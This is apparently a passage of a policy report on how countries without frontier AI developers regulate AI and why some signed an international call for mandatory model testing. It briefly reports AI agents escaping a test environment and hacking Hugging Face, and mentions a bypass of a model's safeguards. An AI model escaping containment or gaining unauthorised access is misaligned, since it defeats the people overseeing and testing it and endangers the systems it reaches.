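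| Singapore | 4 | Three laws, two of them for single sectors | Voluntary frameworks and testing tools |
| Kenya | 4 | None | Strategy, code of practice, AI bill |
| UAE | 3 | 2 provisions, in a Dubai financial free zone | Ethics principles and central bank guidance |
| Chile | 3 | None | AI bill only |
| Nigeria | 2 | None | Digital economy bill only |
| Peru | 1 | A criminal statute | None recorded |
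| South Africa | 0 | None | None; draft policy withdrawn in April 2026 |

Six of the nine act in at least three areas, compared with ten of the other eleven jurisdictions. Brazil is the only one of the nine with more than one provision in every area, but much of its binding law is narrow. One of its rules gives courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI, and another covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Both rules carry real consequences, but neither applies to the developer of the model.

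In South Africa, the starkest case, the president endorsed the call for mandatory testing five months after the country's only candidate for a frontier AI rule was withdrawn. The endorsement may still be sincere, since a government that cannot test models itself might reasonably prefer an international rule to a national one. But South Africa has no law on general-purpose AI for a shared standard to build on.

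Some of the most ambitious language is in non-binding documents. Under the UAE's ethics principles, AI systems should not be able to hurt or deceive humans autonomously, and India's guidelines would require human approval before an AI system takes a critical action. Negotiators could borrow such wording, although no two of these texts define the danger the same way. India is also the only jurisdiction that deliberately left out penalties. Its planned AI incident database would carry none, so that companies have less reason to hide failures.

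Several of the drafts sort AI systems by how risky their use is, as the EU does, and a Chilean expert described Chile's bill as closely modelled on the EU's act. This counts against the two-bloc picture, which predicts that a country's AI law will resemble its main supplier's, though researchers who start from European categories will notice European borrowings more easily than American or Chinese ones. Outside South Korea, countries have taken up the EU's rules for high-risk uses but not its separate class of general-purpose models, which is the part that deals with frontier AI.

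### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. South Korea is an American ally, so the act is useful mainly for comparison. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to assess whether they comply before they launch a product there.

South Korea's strictest safety duties apply to "high-performance AI". According to the law firm ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a model falls into this category only if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, represents the state of the art, and could widely and significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would escape South Korea's strictest duties but face the EU's, unless its developer rebutted the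 presumption that they apply.

The duty falls on the developer that trained the model, not on the businesses that use it, although a company that substantially modifies a model can become responsible for it. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), these developers may have to run a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. A draft notice, which the law firm Baker Botts described in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, would specify how to identify, assess and reduce risks, how to manage incidents and which results to submit. Developers assess the risks themselves, so this falls short of an independent test before release.

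The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to give users the advance notice that the transparency rules require, failing to appoint a local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Skipping a risk assessment is not one of them, so the ministry would first have to order the developer to fix the problem and could impose a fine only if the developer refused.

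The requirement to appoint a representative is meant for foreign companies with no office in South Korea. The draft thresholds in Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* include total revenue of 1 trillion won, annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country. The largest American developers probably pass at least one. A representative gives the ministry someone to send orders to, which may be more useful to it than the fine.

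None of these sanctions is in use yet. Yoo (2026) reported for MLex that the government promised a grace period of at least one year for investigations and fines, and the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim says it also covers corrective orders. As of December 2026, the act is in force, but the ministry has suspended enforcement until late January 2027 at the earliest.

South Korea, the only country outside the EU to have written binding safety duties for frontier developers, may also have had nothing to enforce. A news report reposted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* said the government thought no model then in existence met the threshold for those duties. That judgement was about the models of January 2026 and may already be out of date.

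### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Bill 2338 would apply to both developers of AI and deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. Their duties would depend on the system's risk class. The Brazilian company Brownpipe, in *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil*, gives medical diagnosis, border control and emergency management as examples of high-risk uses, which would face stricter rules. Systems of "excessive risk", such as autonomous weapons, would be illegal. The Senate left social media algorithms off the high-risk list, which proved controversial.

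Brazil's bill would require providers to assess risks and report serious incidents, but Schwab and colleagues note that it leaves the reporting deadline to an authority that has not yet set one. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about $8 million) or 2 percent of annual revenue, according to the software vendor FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*. The maximum is hundreds of times South Korea's and large enough for a large company to take seriously.

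The bill is not law, however. A Senate committee approved the text on 5 December 2024 (Zanatta and Rielli, *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, 2024), and the full Senate passed it unanimously five days later. It has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since March 2025. The Chamber's president agreed to a timetable with a vote on 27 May 2026, but the vote did not take place that day. On 21 August the bill was still waiting for the Chamber committee's report and had no new date for a vote, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026).

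The Chamber's approval might not be the final step. In Brazil, only the executive may propose new administrative structures, so the government sent a companion bill in December 2025 to create the system of regulators. The Chamber has to combine the two bills. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* notes that if the deputies change the text significantly, it must go back to the Senate.

### The Kenyan and Nigerian drafts

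Kenya's bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, who would sort systems into four risk classes, from minimal to unacceptable. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest, The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes high-risk systems as those used in critical sectors such as healthcare, finance, education and public administration. Providers and deployers of a high-risk system would have to assess its risks and its effect on human rights before deployment. They would also have to reduce the risks, keep documentation and secure the system.

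Deploying a high-risk system without the assessment would be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to five million shillings (roughly $40,000), up to two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of the offence and failed to exercise due diligence would also be guilty. The prison term makes this the harshest of the four texts on paper, but it would be easiest to apply to people within reach of a Kenyan court, who are more likely to run local organisations that use AI, such as clinics, than foreign labs that develop it.

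The bill fits frontier AI awkwardly because its high-risk class depends on where a system is used. A powerful general model might face few duties until a bank or a hospital adopted it. The commissioner could perhaps place a dangerous model in the "unacceptable" class, which covers severe threats, but the bill specifies no capability test or compute threshold for doing so. However, the commissioner would update the classes with regard to international standards, and aligning Kenya with such standards is one of the bill's stated purposes. If a shared standard for frontier AI were created, Kenya could therefore apply at least some of it without passing a second law.

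Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored Kenya's AI bill, which had its first reading on 2 April 2026. Later that month, Ngugi (2026) reported in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens* that doubts remained about whether the bill's ambition matched Kenya's circumstances. The bill was still in committee at the end of July.

Nigeria put its AI rules inside a much larger bill on electronic transactions and digital government. The *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill 2025* (2025), published by the National Assembly, places obligations on "artificial intelligence agents", which seems to mean companies and other organisations rather than software. According to WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026), the national IT agency would classify systems by risk and require yearly impact assessments for high-stakes uses in finance,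 public administration and surveillance. Fines could reach 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2 percent of annual revenue, though only the percentage would be a significant penalty for a large foreign developer.

WeeTracker reported in January 2026 that the bill was expected to become law by March. In July Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, said it was at its third reading and would pass within weeks, according to THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). He also said the 78-page text could not be flawless and would need further review. The bill had not become law when Schwab and colleagues closed their survey three weeks later.

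## Why have six countries in similar positions chosen differently?

India, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Kenya all rely on foreign developers for frontier AI. When Finland and Norway published the Call for Control in September 2026, all six except India and Brazil had signed it. The statement stayed open for signature, so India's and Brazil's absence from the first list was not a refusal. But the countries that signed at once took some political risk, because Donald Trump had just made his hostility clear.

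Seven months earlier, all six had endorsed a declaration that India drafted as host of an AI summit and that committed them to much less.

### India

India's most visible AI ties are with the United States. It missed the first Pax Silica summit in December 2025, and the American ambassador invited it to join the following month (Varghese, *Pax Silica*, Gulf News explainer, 2026). India signed on 20 February 2026, during its own AI summit in New Delhi. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, called the move "resilient collaboration with trusted partners who share our values" (*India Plugs Into Pax Silica as AI Supply Chains Realign*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). That same week Google announced three subsea cables from India's east coast and new fibre routes between India and the United States. India's disputed border with China also gives it a security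 reason to lean toward the United States.

India and American companies depend on each other. A Google executive at the summit said India was one of the few countries where powering AI is viable, and American companies want access to its market of 1.4 billion people. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the boost that accompanied the summit at $200 billion.

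The AI Impact Summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South. Its declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published in full, has seven themes. Most concern access to computing, skills, science, energy and growth. The declaration does not oblige developers to test their models. Its passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. It also welcomes a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of shared tools, benchmarks and good practice.

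That helps to explain why so many countries endorsed the declaration. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the organisers had held it back for a day to get past 80 signatories, according to Imaz Press' *Des dizaines de pays appellent à une "IA sûre, digne de confiance"*. The ministry's list now has 90 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Washington had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued that its support this time showed that the text contained what the AI industry approved of. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful. He thought the commitments were not completely negligible and wanted countries to build binding laws on them. Kak's reading fits the text better on frontier testing, because the declaration gives legislators little to build on beyond the benchmarks in the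 Commons.

On 22 September, the day after the Call appeared, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged Global South countries meeting in New York to use their existing platforms so that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", as Outlook India reported. According to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar urges Global South*, he also said that countries should not accept choke points in supply chains, that trade should not reduce the Global South to "mere consumers", and that AI must not create new divides. He wanted the Global South to be part of the structures that make decisions about its future. Four days later he told the UN General Assembly that each nation had the right to shape its own AI ecosystem, including by developing its own models (NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*).

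In these reported remarks, Jaishankar did not say why India is absent from the Call, and the concerns he raised don't explain it. The Call already says that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. It asks governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, and it proposes an institution that UN members would create. Kenya and South Africa signed it, though they have good reason to share Jaishankar's concerns.

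The remark about national models comes closer to giving a reason. A government that hopes to have its own frontier developers might hesitate over a standard that would later apply to them, though this is a guess about motive. The complaint about choke points is hard to reconcile with joining Pax Silica, which according to Varghese keeps most access to advanced chips and tools inside the group. American officials would reply that the coalition exists to remove a Chinese choke point, which is roughly what the US official who signed with India said.

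### Singapore

Chatham House, a London think tank, names Singapore as a country well placed to hedge, by which it means combining chips, cloud services and models from several foreign suppliers while building national capability where independence matters most. Hedging takes money, contracts that let the government switch suppliers, and staff who can make American, European and Chinese technology work together. Chatham House adds that it suits countries with no immediate threat to their existence, because a threatened state needs a protector. Hedging can also strain diplomatic relations, since a country that buys from rival powers may lose the trust of all of them.

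Singapore hedges, but it leans towards Washington on supply chains, where it was a founding signatory of Pax Silica. It also signed the Call, and a month later it proposed the pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. It has therefore done more than any of the other five to put the Call into practice. At home it still relies mainly on voluntary frameworks and testing tools.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained the signature in a Facebook post on 22 September, which The Straits Times quoted. He wrote that Singapore wanted to make good use of AI but that more powerful AI brought risks, and that "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation". He also wanted practical ways to involve more countries.

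Of the reasons these governments gave, Wong's is the most directly about safety. His argument is sound for a small state, because an AI agent running on a server abroad can break into a Singaporean hospital's network, and no rule about products sold in Singapore would prevent it. The July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the software repository Hugging Face showed that the danger was real.

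But Wong's premise is just as true of India and Brazil. Risks that cross borders reach every country, so they cannot explain why some governments signed and others did not. His argument also does not explain Singapore's caution at home, because Singapore could cooperate internationally and still require foreign developers to submit test results before selling to its banks or ministries. Singapore may fear that companies would skip a small market with its own rules. That would be a sensible worry, but Wong does not mention it in his post.

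### The United Arab Emirates

Among the six, the UAE has made the clearest bargain with the United States. Chatham House uses it as an example of alignment from a position of strength. It had capital, energy and a useful location to bargain with. The UAE became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American programme of very large data centres. In doing so it gave up the aim of full technological independence in return for investment and access to advanced American models. In January 2026 it joined Pax Silica, whose members, according to Varghese, get preferred access to advanced chips and frontier systems while outsiders face tighter export controls.

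On this account, the UAE is barely non-aligned. Yet its foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, was among the first to sign the Call, endorsing mandatory testing while Washington was attacking the idea. Chatham House warns that countries which align may have to adopt the superpower's standards and values even when they would prefer others. If so, the UAE should have been the last of the six to sign. At home, the UAE's rules are mostly guidance.

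The only evidence of the Emirati government's reasons is the text that the minister signed, which is less than there is for Singapore. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland warns of AI systems that get around testing safeguards and gain unauthorised access to real-world systems. It also says that governments must act to realise AI's potential, which would appeal to a country that has invested heavily in the technology. A serious accident could reduce the value of those investments, so Abu Dhabi may see safety rules as a way to protect them.

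But more than twenty leaders and ministers signed the same statement, so its text can't show why the UAE signed. Emirati officials may have judged that Washington would not punish anyone over a non-binding statement, or that the UAE's money and energy made it too valuable to punish. Having the foreign minister sign, as Bahrain and Türkiye also did, could have been a way to keep the gesture modest, or could have just depended on who was in New York that week. If a binding rule were proposed, a government that had signed because the text was harmless would back away from a duty to test, while one that was confident of its leverage might accept it.

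### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan wants to become a regional centre for AI. Kemelova (2026), in *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions*, lists a dedicated AI law, national language models, the region's most powerful supercomputer and plans for a "Data Center Valley" of up to one gigawatt. A project of that size needs imported chips and probably a lot of foreign money, and Kazakhstan has sought both from more than one source.

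In late June 2026 Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, was in Washington to sign a joint statement on the AI Opportunity Partnership. *Kazakhstan Joins Global AI Partnership to Advance Trusted International Cooperation* (Raimbekova, 2026) reports that the statement covers pro-innovation policy, wider access to computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. It appears to be the American-led statement in favour of light regulation that 35 countries had signed by August. Three weeks later, in Shanghai, Madiyev signed the agreement to found WAICO. In September President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed the Call.

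Qatar, like Kazakhstan, has ties to both camps. It joined Pax Silica in January, and Kemelova names it among WAICO's founders, so the two organisations' memberships seem to overlap.

Kazakhstan's commitment to WAICO is still incomplete. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China became the first country to ratify the agreement only in November, so Kazakhstan had signed but not ratified it by then.

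Madiyev explained his government's motives after the ceremony in Shanghai, saying that countries now compete for talent, computing power and data, as well as for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules". He told reporters that WAICO marked a move from declarations to practical collaboration, according to El Financiero. Kazakhstan has offered to host the organisation's first meeting in Astana and also wants to host its regional office for Central Asia.

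These are general reasons to join international initiatives. None of them concerns dangerous models, so they don't explain why Tokayev endorsed the Call, which is almost entirely about such models. He may have seen it as another chance to take part in international discussions. He has also argued for more international cooperation on the problems AI creates, so his concern may be sincere.

For now, Kazakhstan can reconcile its commitments by limiting any tests to foreign frontier developers. If the United States or China objected to the tests, Kazakhstan would have to disappoint one of its partners, and it is hard to predict which one from its record of signing everything.

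### Brazil

Brazil depends on foreign computing even for its own research. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, said in Agência Brasil's *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA* (2026) that if he received 10 million reais for AI projects, he would have to spend half of it on cloud storage from companies such as Amazon or China's Huawei. He thinks Brazil should work more closely with China but will learn little from it without building its own infrastructure.

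Brazil's ties with China are growing. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) mentions closer dialogue on cloud computing, semiconductors, digital infrastructure and critical minerals. Forum Macao promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries, so it has reason to present the relationship favourably. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026) reports that Brazil also continues to seek Western technology and capital. It interprets Brazil's WAICO membership, alongside an AI bill that resembles the EU's law, as a hedge.

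Brazil has committed itself to little on frontier safety. It signed the WAICO agreement and the New Delhi declaration, and its AI bill is still in Congress. In November 2026 it joined a new international pledge on AI at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, but Folha de Pernambuco's *Brasil assina na COP31 pacto global por IA sustentável e empregos* describes a promise to deal with data centres' energy and water use and the jobs threatened by automation, rather than frontier safety. Brazil's representative said his speech had stressed the protection of workers. The government is evidently willing to sign AI texts, but it gives more priority to domestic concerns such as jobs than to the risk of losing control of a model.

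Brazil says it must not depend on either the Chinese or the Western model, and that it talks to every initiative that could help it achieve digital sovereignty. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has said AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation in the hands of billionaires. He wants intergovernmental governance in which every state has a seat.

By that standard, the Call should have appealed to Lula more than WAICO did. WAICO began with 29 members and a headquarters in Shanghai, while the Call asks all UN members to explore a common institution. A government that talks to everyone could have signed both, as Kazakhstan did. South Africa may also have signed both, since The Rio Times lists it among WAICO's founders.

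Concern about open models may be one reason for Brazil's absence from the Call. Agência Brasil describes WAICO's purpose as global governance built on open-source AI, which any company or organisation can take and adapt. A country that resents paying foreign suppliers has a lot to gain from that. Mandatory testing could delay open releases or prevent some, so Brazilian officials may have seen the Call as a threat to their cheapest way of becoming independent of those suppliers. However, Lula's public remarks don't make this argument, and Kazakhstan's example shows that interest in WAICO's open models need not keep a country away from the Call.

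### Kenya

Kenya's relative dependence on American and Chinese suppliers is harder to establish than that of the other five countries. Kenya has a security tie to the United States, which designated it a major non-NATO ally in 2024.

President William Ruto signed the Call in September, and Kenya had endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February. Its AI bill remains a draft.

As with the UAE, the evidence for the Kenyan government's reasons is the text its leader signed. Two of the Call's demands suit Kenya particularly well: access to trusted evaluation for countries in all regions, and shared reports of serious safety incidents, which Kenya currently has no right to see. A country in that position gives up almost nothing by signing and might gain a good deal.

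But the same reasoning applies to Nigeria, which was not on the first list. The organisers recruited leaders partly through personal contacts, which may explain the difference.

### Testing three explanations

Dependence on a supplier is the explanation closest to the two-bloc picture. If it is right, we would expect a country not to sign a text that its main supplier opposes or declines to sign.

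Another possible explanation is that governments' choices depend on their capacity to evaluate models. If so, those that cannot test frontier AI themselves should be the keenest on the Call, because it promises them access to other people's expertise.

Or governments may mainly want to help write the rules. That would lead them to sign early, since early signatories get to work on the details.

The table compares these predictions with what each country did in September.

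| Country | Among the first to sign the Call | Dependence on a supplier | Capacity to evaluate | Wish for a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |
| Singapore | Yes | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| UAE | Yes | Does not fit | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Does not fit | Unclear | Fits |
| Brazil | No | Unclear | Unclear | Does not fit |
| Kenya | Yes | Unclear | Probably fits | Unclear |

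Dependence on a major power explains these choices poorly. It can explain India, which had joined Pax Silica and stayed off a list that Washington disliked. But Singapore belongs to the same coalition and signed, and so did the UAE, which relies on American technology more openly than either. Kazakhstan has courted both powers and signed a text that neither supported. Brazil buys from both sides, so dependence does not clearly predict its choice unless one decides in advance which supplier matters more.

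Dependence explains who joins Pax Silica much better than it explains who signs safety statements. The UAE, India and Singapore all stood to gain from secure access to chips, and all three joined. This is probably because a supplier's government can easily exclude a country from a supply-chain agreement, while no country has yet suffered for signing a safety statement. If Washington began to withhold chips or models from countries that required testing, dependence might explain much more than it does today.

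Capacity is difficult to judge because evaluating frontier models is a narrow skill. Kazakhstan has a supercomputer and its own language models, and Silveira says Brazil has university research centres that few countries can match. Neither fact shows that anyone in either country could find out whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen. Kenya probably fits the capacity explanation, but Singapore, which has developed its own testing tools, does not.

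The opposite prediction is that countries with testing skills should be keener, since they would have influence over how the tests work. That would fit Singapore but no longer fit Kenya. Testing skills don't explain much if their expected effect has to be reversed depending on the country.

The wish for a seat comes closest to the reasons the governments give. Madiyev said it outright, Lula has made it a principle, and Jaishankar complained that the Global South was in the back row of decision-making. Wong acted on it by proposing a pilot scheme. But nearly every government wants a seat, so the wish explains little about why they chose differently, and the two that spoke about it most insistently were the two that did not sign. A country that is absent from the expert work that follows the Call has less say in the result.

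A modified version does better. For a small or medium-sized state, joining another country's initiative may be the best available way to have a say. India and Brazil are far larger than the other four and have other forums. Both belong to the G20 and are long-standing members of BRICS, and India had just hosted a summit that produced its own declaration. They may want to help draft a text and see less value in signing one that two Nordic governments had already written. Indonesia and Pakistan, also very populous, were missing from the first list too, but both are WAICO founders, so their absence could equally reflect their ties to China.

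This version also has a weakness, because it was devised after the choices it explains. Only India and Brazil chose differently from the rest, so almost anything those two share and the other four lack will look like the cause. Six cases are too few to separate three explanations that may all be partly true. It is even harder here because the choice was over a non-binding statement, and the motives of two of the governments have to be inferred from wording they shared with twenty others.

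A recorded vote in the UN General Assembly on a duty to test would be better evidence of these countries' motives, because it would force a harder choice. The G20 is unlikely to force one, since it needs consensus. In the General Assembly, every state has a seat and Washington has no veto. If India and Brazil helped to write the resolution and then voted for it, having a say in the rules would look like the main issue. If they had the same chance to help write it and India still abstained under American pressure, dependence on the United States would deserve more weight than the events of September suggest.

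## What does a country without a frontier developer gain or lose by joining?

If outside testers stopped the release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, people in Paraguay would be safer whether or not their government had signed anything. Paraguay could therefore let other countries negotiate the rules, pay for the institution and put up with American annoyance. This is free-riding, which *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) describes as enjoying a public good without helping to pay for it. Kenya and Singapore signed the Call for Control anyway, but a binding standard would burden them more than signing did.

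### Why countries stay out of treaties that would help them

No world government exists to force states to join a treaty or to punish them for breaking it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, starts from this fact to study which treaties can last without outside enforcement. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, requires of such a treaty that no country can do better by staying out and that members want to carry out the punishments they threaten.

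A made-up example shows why the second requirement is so hard to meet. Suppose that a country gives up 3 by cooperating, and that its cooperation gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. A country that drops out is 2 better off unless the others punish it, which they can do only by ceasing to cooperate themselves. If one of four countries drops out, the other three each give up 3 for benefits of 3, so they lose nothing by stopping, and their threat to stop is believable enough to hold the treaty together. If one of ten drops out, the other nine are each still 6 better off carrying on than if they all stopped, so the country that left can expect them to carry on, and the treaty doesn't hold.

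Barrett's general result is that nearly all the world's states can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it. For 200 countries to cooperate, for example, each would have to give up at least 199 units of benefit to receive 200. Getting members to comply is a smaller problem. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had left, so a treaty that deters states from leaving can also deter them from cheating.

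Nordhaus reached a similar conclusion about climate change. In a simplified version of his model, only coalitions of two or three members are stable without penalties for outsiders. Countries acting alone would set carbon prices that average about 12 percent of the efficient level. His remedy is a club, whose members share the cost of something valuable and can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves. The club must benefit every member enough that none wants to leave. His climate club would charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members, and he calculates that a fairly low tariff would attract wide participation as long as the target carbon price was no more than $50 a ton. Barrett makes the same point by comparing two actual treaties. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with non-members, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate had no such deterrent.

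Only a few countries create the danger from frontier AI, whereas every country emits greenhouse gases. A state that stays out of a climate treaty therefore leaves some emissions uncovered. Kenya trains no frontier models, so no Kenyan model would go untested if it stayed out of a testing regime. Kenya has fewer costs to avoid by free-riding, but the other members also have less reason to pay it to join.

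### A simple joining condition

The argument can be reduced to one inequality. A state joins if

V + A + e·D·c > C + R

where:

- **V** is the fixed value of membership, such as a seat in the meetings
- **A** is access that only members get, for example to models, chips or test results
- **D** is the benefit to the country if the standard covered all frontier development
- **e** is the excludable share of D, the part that members can keep from outsiders
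- **c** is the share of the world's frontier capacity that the standard covers, from 0 to 1
- **C** is the cost of compliance
- **R** is the retaliation the country expects from a superpower that dislikes the standard

Only the excludable share of D counts, because a country gets the rest whether it joins or not. Rearranging the inequality shows that a country needs to see coverage c greater than (C + R − V − A) / (e·D) before it joins. The table gives this threshold for several cases, all with V = 2 and D = 10.

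| Case | A | e | C | R | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members keep all the benefits | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Members keep a quarter | 0 | 0.25 | 6 | 0 | 1.6, so it never joins |
| The same, with access for members | 2 | 0.25 | 6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The same, with access and retaliation | 2 | 0.25 | 6 | 1 | 1.2, so it never joins |
| Cheap compliance | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Cheap compliance with retaliation | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |

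In the second case, the country would gain 10 from a standard with full coverage and lose 6 by complying with it, but it stays out because it gets 7.5 of the 10 without joining. Membership adds only the other 2.5 plus the seat. Access worth 2 would persuade it to join, but only if the standard covers more than 80 percent of frontier capacity, which is impossible without the American developers. A penalty of 2 on outsiders, like Nordhaus' tariff, would have the same effect, but a poor country would probably resent it more.

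The numbers are illustrative, and nobody could put a reliable figure on D. The condition also treats one country's choice in isolation, although governments watch their neighbours and may follow them in. It assumes that safety rises steadily with coverage, but a single untested model could cause the worst accident. It also leaves out timing, although a government pays for a regulator now and the protection may come under its successors. Finally, A and R can overlap. If a country would lose American models by joining, that loss belongs in R, and counting the same models under A as well would distort the sum.

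Governments talk about V more than the other terms. António Guterres told the conference in Shanghai in July that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But there are now several forums, and a small foreign ministry can staff only a limited number of them. The other terms are easier to check against what happened in 2026.

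### Who got access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and did not release it to the public. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists those with access by early June, including twelve partners (mainly American technology companies and banks), more than forty organisations that Anthropic did not name, and the US government. The UK AI Security Institute received the model and published an evaluation of it, and the EU said Anthropic had offered it access after talks. OpenAI released a cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited group and decided to include the European Commission.

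Chatham House describes the rest of the world as excluded from AI models that can find security holes. A central bank with such a model can look for holes in its own systems before criminals find them, so a regime that gave its members early access for defence would offer them a large benefit (A).

But no government is known to have got access to Mythos by adopting a safety standard. Britain had an institute that could test the model, and the EU had a regulator and a large market, which probably explains why Anthropic dealt with them. Kenya belongs to the same international network for sharing information about AI risks as Britain and the EU, but it does not appear among those with access. Joining a safety body evidently does not bring access unless whoever controls a model agrees to give it to members.

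### The American order of June 2026

Access can also end very quickly. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive required Anthropic to suspend all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that the finding justified a recall.

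The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the US controls on these models as the first major American use of export controls on AI models rather than chips. On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. It lifted the controls four days later (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), and general access began to return on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for releasing future models and to report malicious activity.

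Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export controls because they were convenient. If that is right, the order was more a crude safety measure than an attempt to deprive foreigners. A hospital in Singapore would still have lost the model, and the first users to get Mythos 5 back were American. The order made no exception for allies or members of Pax Silica. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that users outside the United States can lose a frontier model overnight if the American government wishes.

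The government then kept control over later releases. At its request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a preview for a small group of partners, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a supposedly voluntary review has become a licence in practice. The government reportedly completed the framework for that review in August but has kept it secret. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, but objects that nobody has published the criteria for choosing which organisations get early access.

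For other countries, an especially important open question in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company might be unable to give a Singaporean evaluator the access that a shared testing standard would require. Members would then be unable to take part in testing they had agreed to.

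All this lowers the value of A. If access is worth 2 but has an even chance of disappearing when a country needs it, its expected value is only 1. The coverage needed in the third row of the table then rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and the country stays out. In a separate study, Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to negotiate written guarantees of access and the conditions for suspending it. Such a guarantee would help in a commercial dispute, but it seems less likely to have stopped an order issued on national security grounds.

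### Chips, training and open models

The United States also decides who can buy many of the best chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to many countries. Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes an official promising American technology to "trusted foreign countries" instead. Most buyers gained from the change, but a country can plan more easily around a published quota than around Washington's judgment of whether it can be trusted.

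China's offers target poorer countries more directly. The day after governments signed the WAICO agreement, Xi Jinping announced 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, along with cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. Split evenly among a hundred countries, that would be fifty places each, which could make a real difference to a ministry with almost no trained officials but would not give it a team that can test frontier models. Xi offered the places to developing countries in general, and a country does not have to adopt any safety standard to get them.

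Chinese open models are probably worth more. Lawfare puts them at roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, up from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and expects American restrictions to push more developing countries in the same direction. As these alternatives improve, a country loses less if it falls out with Washington. For now, they are better substitutes for American models in ordinary work than in cyber defence, where RUSI thinks closed models keep an advantage in the hardest tasks.

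Neither power requires a country to adopt a safety standard in order to receive these benefits. A is small for now because the countries behind a standard can offer new members only what they control themselves, such as test results, incident reports and help from their evaluators.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

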